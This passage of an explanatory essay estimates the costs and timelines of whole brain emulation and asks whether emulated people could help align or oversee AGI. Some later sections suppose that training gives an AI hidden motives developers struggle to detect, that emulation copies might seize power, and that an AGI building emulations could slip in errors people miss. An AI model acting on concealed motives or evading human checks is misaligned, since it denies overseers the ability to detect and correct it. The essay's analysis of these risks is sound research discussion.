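Researchers could delete the images after extracting the list, but they would lose any detail that later turned out to matter. Compression is a safer way to save space. One method has reduced electron microscope data 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would bring the human images down to about 19 exabytes. But successful tracing does not show that the compressed images keep the small differences in synapse size that might matter for memory.

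### Imaging and proofreading costs

The only complete connectomes are of small animals. Schons puts the cost of the original worm map at about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals at about $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and more branched. Correcting the reconstruction of a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and this proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. For a whole connectome to cost around a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

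All figures for whole mammalian brains are estimates. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and could take up to 17 years. Proofreading made up over 95% of the expected cost.

That balance may already have changed. In 2025 Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that joins fragments of neurons and checks whether the result has a plausible shape. It increased proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, that would cost $74 million. Without the 84-fold gain, it would cost about $6 billion, close to the bottom of the Wellcome range. However,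 the test used high-quality images, and poorer ones would need more correction.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scaling up by volume gives:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging by electron microscope (Wellcome estimate) | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading (Wellcome estimate) | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed | $74 million | $180 billion |

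Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading a human brain would be unaffordable for almost anyone unless software did nearly all of it. Proofreading is the step that better AI is most likely to make cheap. Imaging is harder to speed up because it depends on physical machines. At 200 million voxels per second, one 91-beam microscope would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain.

Schons is more optimistic. Assuming proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, he expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a path to a mouse map for $100 million. He multiplies by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones. His estimates are the same whether the automation comes from tracing software such as PATHFINDER or from barcodes, but nobody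 has yet used either on a whole mammalian brain.

### The price of repeated staining

The cost of expansion microscopy depends on how fast the microscopes work. At the speed of the LICONN demonstration, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. A faster microscope design called ExA-SPIM images 946 million voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000 per microscope, but its resolution is far too low to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging a human brain would take about 16,500 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would require 16,500 microscopes, costing $2.9 to $4.1 billion, while finishing in five years would require a fifth as many. These costs exclude staff, chemicals, buildings and data storage.

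Each extra round of staining requires imaging the brain again, so the table assumes one full pass for the structure and another for each round of molecular labels.

| Scan | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a one-year scan |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 16,500 | $2.9–4.1 billion |
| Structure and 4 molecular rounds at full resolution | 82,000 | $14–21 billion |
| Structure and 20 molecular rounds at full resolution | 346,000 | $61–87 billion |
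| Structure and 4 molecular rounds with voxels twice as wide | 24,700 | $4.3–6.2 billion |

The scan in the last row takes much less time than the one in the second because doubling the width of a voxel reduces the number of voxels by a factor of eight, so the four molecular rounds together add only half as much time as the structural pass. Blurrier images would often be enough to match a protein to a synapse, since most synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide.

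Sampling would save even more, since four full-resolution rounds on 1% of the tissue would add only 4% to the imaging time. But samples would not be enough if each synapse keeps its own molecular record of past learning, and the microscopes could then cost several times as much.

### Running the model

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain emulation vary even more than those of scanning costs. In 2008 the computing estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending mainly on the level of detail.

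The simplest spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model used for the fly, needs about 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels explicitly, needs a few hundred to more than a thousand. Dividing the neuron into five connected compartments, so that the model can represent events in its dendrites, multiplies this by about five. For 86 billion neurons, the totals are:

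simple neurons: 86 × 10⁹ × 40 × 1,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

detailed neurons: 86 × 10⁹ × 5 × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Synapses add much more computation, because there are about 2,000 for every neuron. If each takes eight operations to update and the model updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, they need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the choice of neuron model barely affects the total. Most of these updates are unnecessary, because no spike has reached the synapse since the last one. An event-driven model updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once a second and each update takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

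| | All synapses updated every 0.1 ms | Synapses updated only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Detailed neurons | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of their report, estimate that emulating a human brain would require about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. For comparison, El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They estimate that a mouse brain would require 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Schons calculates that, with the simplest neuron models, this would take about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

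Moving data is a bigger obstacle than calculating. In the largest completed test, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the processors had to wait for signals from one another. The test shows that computers can simulate a network of roughly this size, but the team estimated the network's connections from brain scans far too coarse to show single neurons, so it was not a copy of anyone's brain.

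None of these estimates includes the storage an emulation would need to form long-term memories. Storing four 32-bit numbers for each synapse takes about 2.7 petabytes. If the update rules needed another four numbers per synapse to track recent activity and chemical state, the total would double to 5.4 petabytes, about as much fast memory as El Capitan has. A model that tracked every kinase molecule at every synapse would need far more.

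## Could emulation come soon enough to be a route to aligned AI?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. This is hard because training can give an AI motives that nobody intended and that developers struggle to detect. An emulation would start with the motives of the person it copied. Some researchers have therefore proposed creating emulations before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can, or using emulations to keep AGI under control. The proposal needs four things to be true:

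1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's values.
2. Someone can choose a person who deserves this much trust.
3. Copies of that person could do or oversee work that makes AI safer.
4. The copies would exist in time to do it.

### The case for copying a trusted person

Anna Salamon set out the case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that values differ widely even among animals and that an AI's values could differ far more, so few possible AIs would leave room for people. Emulations would be more or less human, so researchers understand them better and could prepare safeguards before the technology exists. Her conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* suggests using psychology to select candidates in advance and designing institutions that give the copies good reasons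 to cooperate.

Because emulations would be software, researchers could also test a copy, restart it from the same saved state and test it again in a different situation. Emulations might also think much faster than people. Salamon imagined a country four years ahead of its rivals in an arms race. If its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures.

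She did not expect a world of emulations to be stable. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones, and a group of copies of one person might seize power. Competition could also favour copies that had lost their human values, a concern she took from Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. She therefore saw emulation as a temporary stage that would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

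*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes a more modest role, in which imperfect emulations and narrow AI systems police dangerous AI without becoming superintelligent. It lists the economist Robin Hanson among earlier writers who suggested using emulations as a limited, safer form of AI.

### Would the copies be trustworthy and useful?

A perfect copy of a decent person might still behave badly. It would have no ordinary human life, it might be able to edit its own mind, and it could have more power than anyone has held before. How people behave in familiar circumstances is weak evidence of how they would behave in these. If the copy is imperfect, its character might also drift as it learns.

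The choice of candidates is also limited, because present scanning methods destroy the brain. The trusted person must already have died or be willing to die. A thousand copies of one person would not be independent judges, because if the original tends to overlook a certain kind of deception, every copy will too.

Developers might not wait for an accurate emulation of a suitable person. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. As the title implies, he was concerned that less trustworthy ones might come first.

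Salamon's arms-race example depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. A four-year lead gives 4,000 years of thinking time at 1,000 times human speed, but only 20 years at five times. At a hundredth of human speed, roughly that of the Fudan simulation, it gives about two weeks.

Running an emulation at very high speeds would be difficult. Brain models often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At 1,000 times human speed, the computer would have to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. Processors could exchange signals less often than every step, because a spike takes around a millisecond to affect another neuron. But at this speed that delay would shrink to a microsecond, about the time one message takes to cross a fast computer network. An emulation this fast would need very different hardware from today's data centres.

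Emulations would also be expensive to run. If one needs 20,000 graphics processors, as Schons estimates for the simplest neuron models, and each costs $2 an hour to rent, an hour of thought at human speed costs $40,000. A living expert paid $200 an hour would be 200 times cheaper. The same processors could run 1,250 copies of an AI model that needs 16 of them. Emulations would therefore be a poor source of general research labour, and would be worth their cost only in work where being human matters, such as judging whether people would approve of a plan.

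Some of this work might not need an emulation that can learn for years. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), readers discussed using many short-lived copies that start from the same saved state and pass tasks and notes to one another. The essay's author doubted that this could solve hard problems if each copy lasted 30 minutes, found it somewhat plausible at five to ten hours, and thought a month would probably be enough.

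These are guesses, which the author suggests improving by asking scientists to recall a problem that took them six months and to judge whether colleagues given only their notes from the third month could have finished in another four and a half. If the answer is usually no, much of a researcher's progress consists of things learned but not written down. The copies would then need update rules that work for at least as long as that learning takes.

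### A person, a generic brain or a trained model

People often discuss "human-derived AI" without distinguishing three products that need very different data. Only one of them, a copy of an individual, lets people choose whom to trust. It needs that person's engrams, so all the open questions about synaptic strength, silent synapses and molecular states apply. A person's temperament may survive the loss of many memories, as it does in some patients with amnesia. But people trust a judge or a scientist partly for what that person knows, so the copy must preserve that knowledge too.

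A generic human-like brain would combine data from many people. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because no single brain is likely to supply enough data. Cell types, typical wiring and learning rules can all come from different brains. Learned connections are harder to combine. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses in a row multiply to 6. One brain has strengths of 1 and 6, and another has 6 and 1. Averaging them gives 3.5 and 3.5, whose product is 12.25, so the averaged circuit fails even though both originals work.

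The builders would therefore have to take the learned connections from one adult or let the model learn its own. Taking them from one adult would involve most of the difficulties of copying an individual. A model that learned its own would need no one's engrams, but it would need accurate update rules and something like a childhood. Twenty years of experience would take four years even at five times human speed. This model might have human instincts, but it would be a new person whose character nobody knew in advance.

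Its alignment benefit would depend on those instincts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that supply innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), he distinguishes "controlled" AGI from "social-instinct" AGI, which would have drives modelled on those that make people care about one another. A generic brain with an accurate cortex but faulty drives could be intelligent but not humane.

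Researchers might gain some of this benefit without emulating anyone. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the deep-brain circuits for reward, self-control and social behaviour, and using them as clues to better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. This would require imaging far less tissue than the whole brain. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, and imaging it would take about 55 microscope-years at a speed that would take 16,500 for the whole brain. Adding the brainstem would raise that several-fold. Researchers would still need experiments to find out which cells produce compassion, for example, and how.

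An AI model trained on brain recordings doesn't need a map of synapses. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) describes a plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on it. The project will use two methods that can't show what a single synapse stores: magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons through the skull.

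A model trained on recordings of brain activity would be a simulation, like a model trained on someone's diary, and would have no direct evidence of memories that never came up during the recordings. The training might still lead an AI to represent situations more as people do, but the AI could fail in situations unlike those in the recordings. AI developers most need to know what a system will do in those unfamiliar situations.

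| Product | What the memory evidence requires | What it offers for alignment | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an individual | That person's wiring, synaptic strengths and any molecular states that store memories | A chosen person whose character others know | Little, if the copy is accurate and stays so |
| Generic human-like brain | No particular person's memories if it learns its own, but accurate update rules | Human drives, if the builders get them right | A known character and a record of past conduct |
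| AI trained on brain recordings | Almost nothing about how synapses store memories | Perhaps more human-like concepts and judgements | The internal causes of human behaviour |

### What if the research only partly succeeds?

Research on emulation could also make AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very valuable, but argues that researchers would have to build many partial ones first. A partial emulation might be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or a working copy of the cortex's learning method without the drives that make people humane. AI companies could use these partial emulations long before anyone could emulate a whole person. The essay concludes that solving from 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, and that most projects would end up in that range.

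Filling gaps with machine learning makes this worse. Suppose a team cannot measure how neurons change over a day, so it trains an artificial learning rule until the model performs well. The model might then resemble a person for 30 seconds but become less human as it learns, because many learning rules that perform well differ from the ones people have. Leaving out learning avoids this problem, but the essay argues that an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

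Salamon saw the same difficulty, since the three inputs to emulation in her account (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI. Bostrom has argued that AI based loosely on the brain would be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, addressed part of this worry before the essay appeared. He agrees that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that somebody probably would. But he thinks a connectome would reveal little that helps build it. A connectome of the cortex would mostly show what an animal has learned, and little about how it learns. A connectome of the hypothalamus and brainstem could reveal hundreds of specialised circuits that bear on human motives. Having a stored human connectome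 would also shorten the remaining work once researchers understood the brain, perhaps enough for emulation to arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI.

Byrnes also lists reasons why emulation might still arrive years later. For example, engineers might find that the brain's algorithms run best on chips in a form quite unlike neurons. An AI could use that form, but an emulation would need the person's memories translated into it, and the translation might lose information.

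A commenter on the 2026 essay defends emulation research on the grounds that a project would start with flies and mice, whose emulations could not run out of control. The commenter adds that people of ordinary ability could check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse more easily than they can check whether an advanced AI is aligned. This is an advantage, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because learning rules discovered in a mouse might be just as useful to an AI company as rules discovered in a person.

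How much harm emulation research would do depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from brains. According to the essay, few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. Some investors expect that to change. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to use ideas from the brain to build AI that needs much less power. But today's most capable AI systems came from a different line of work and are improving quickly without brain maps. That makes emulation research less likely to bring AGI closer, but also less likely to produce an emulation before AGI arrives.

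### When do researchers expect emulations?

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He based these dates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts. But he thinks the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s.

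The budget is optimistic, because Schons himself estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment costs. Scanning would have to become much cheaper before the 2040s. His late-2040s forecast is also for a generic brain. He considers transferring a particular person's identity a further and more speculative step, so the forecast does not cover emulating a trusted individual.

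Other forecasts are mostly later or less specific. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human emulation is probably a few decades away, but its article draws on the same report as Schons's essay and quotes him, so it adds little independent support. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a mouse connectome. If that is right, a mouse emulation in the 2030s would require modelling to take very little time after the map was finished. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites Anders Sandberg's median of 2064 for when the technology first becomes available, while the median answer in the survey of neuroscientists was 2125.

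The dates differ partly because of method. Schons estimated when a well-funded engineering programme could achieve emulation, whereas the surveyed neuroscientists estimated when it would actually happen. The assumption about funding matters a great deal because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### How much would proteins and update rules add?

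If a scan must record synaptic proteins, each round of staining makes it take longer. With enough microscopes to image the structure of a human brain in one year, imaging four rounds of molecular labels would add four years at full resolution, or six months at half the resolution.

Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of distinct molecular labels. If each round of staining could show five kinds of molecule, 200 kinds would need 40 rounds, which would take the same microscopes 41 years. Using more microscopes would shorten this, if the tissue could survive so much staining. Labelling only samples of the tissue would also shorten it.

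Finding the update rules could cause a longer delay, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A typical experiment would grow neurons, stimulate them, wait for a set time, preserve them and measure the molecules in their synapses. Preservation kills the cells, so each sample shows only one moment. Suppose the rules depend on 100 types of receiving neuron, 10 chemical conditions and 100 patterns of activity, and researchers want 10 moments for each combination:

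100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 1 million measurements

If the type of the sending neuron also matters and there are 100 such types, the total rises to 100 million. At $100 per measurement, the cost rises from $100 million to $10 billion.

Money can pay for more experiments at once but does little to shorten each one. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. If researchers needed each batch's results to design the next, ten batches would take up to two and a half years just to mature. Measurements from these neurons would also have to match what happens in a living brain, where sleep, hormones and stress affect learning.

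Every later emulation would reuse the work on update rules, but each new person's brain needs its own scan. A generic brain that learns from infancy would need fewer molecular measurements at individual synapses than a copy of an adult, but it would depend even more on the update rules.

### Which steps could AI shorten?

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is more than 20 years away at somewhat under half. Even on this fairly cautious view, AGI would probably arrive before Schons's date for a generic human emulation. Schons began working on emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain that emulation would help.

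Faster AI would also bring emulation closer, but not equally at every step:

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Nearly all of the proofreading | Repeating images that came out badly |
| Finding update rules | Choosing experiments and fitting models | Growing neurons and waiting for them to change |
| Preparing tissue | Planning the work and controlling robots | Fixing, staining and expanding each piece |
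| Imaging | Designing better microscopes and correcting errors | Building the microscopes and exposing every part of the brain |
| Checking the copy | Comparing its behaviour with records of the original | Observing slow changes in memory and character |

Preparing the tissue of a human brain in cubes one millimetre wide would mean handling 1.2 million pieces. If each piece needed an hour and a half of handling, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or about 1,000 people working for a year. Robots could do the handling instead, but someone would have to build them first, and the gels would still need time to set and swell.

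Schons doubts that large gains at some steps would multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of stages that depend on one another and can fail. Simple arithmetic supports him. If modelling and tracing take 80% of a 20-year programme and AI makes them a hundred times faster, the programme still takes just over four years, because the remaining physical work takes as long as before.

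Some sceptics argue that emulation would therefore come after AGI even if AGI did all the intellectual work. One estimate from 2026 is about six months if everything succeeds at the first attempt, and more realistically over a year. A less hurried schedule might allow three months for the first batch of experiments on update rules, three for scanning and testing a mouse, twelve for scanning a human and six for checking the copy, a total of two years if the microscopes are already built. Adding four rounds of molecular labels at full resolution on the same microscopes would extend the total to six years.

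Checking an emulation would be hard to speed up safely. An emulated mouse could run five times faster than life, but researchers would still have to observe the living mouse they compare it with in real time. A human copy would have no living original for comparison. Friends could say whether it seemed like the same person, and researchers could test memories that the person had recorded before death, but neither would show how the copy would behave after years of unfamiliar work.

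If AGI designs the experiments, writes the model and interprets the scan, it has many chances to introduce errors that people would not notice. The AGI must then already be fairly trustworthy, and getting trustworthy AI is the problem the emulation was meant to solve. Emulations could still be used later to check more powerful systems. A reviewer of Byrnes's essay suggests that an AI could also study an emulation to infer human values, even if the emulation runs too slowly to do useful work itself.

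Emulation would have more time to contribute if governments agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Suppose such a pause lasts five years on average and is equally likely to collapse at any moment. The chance that it outlasts a project of t years is e^(−t/5), which is 67% for the two-year schedule and 30% for the six-year one. Even with a pause, whether the copies arrive in time could therefore depend on whether synaptic proteins must be mapped.
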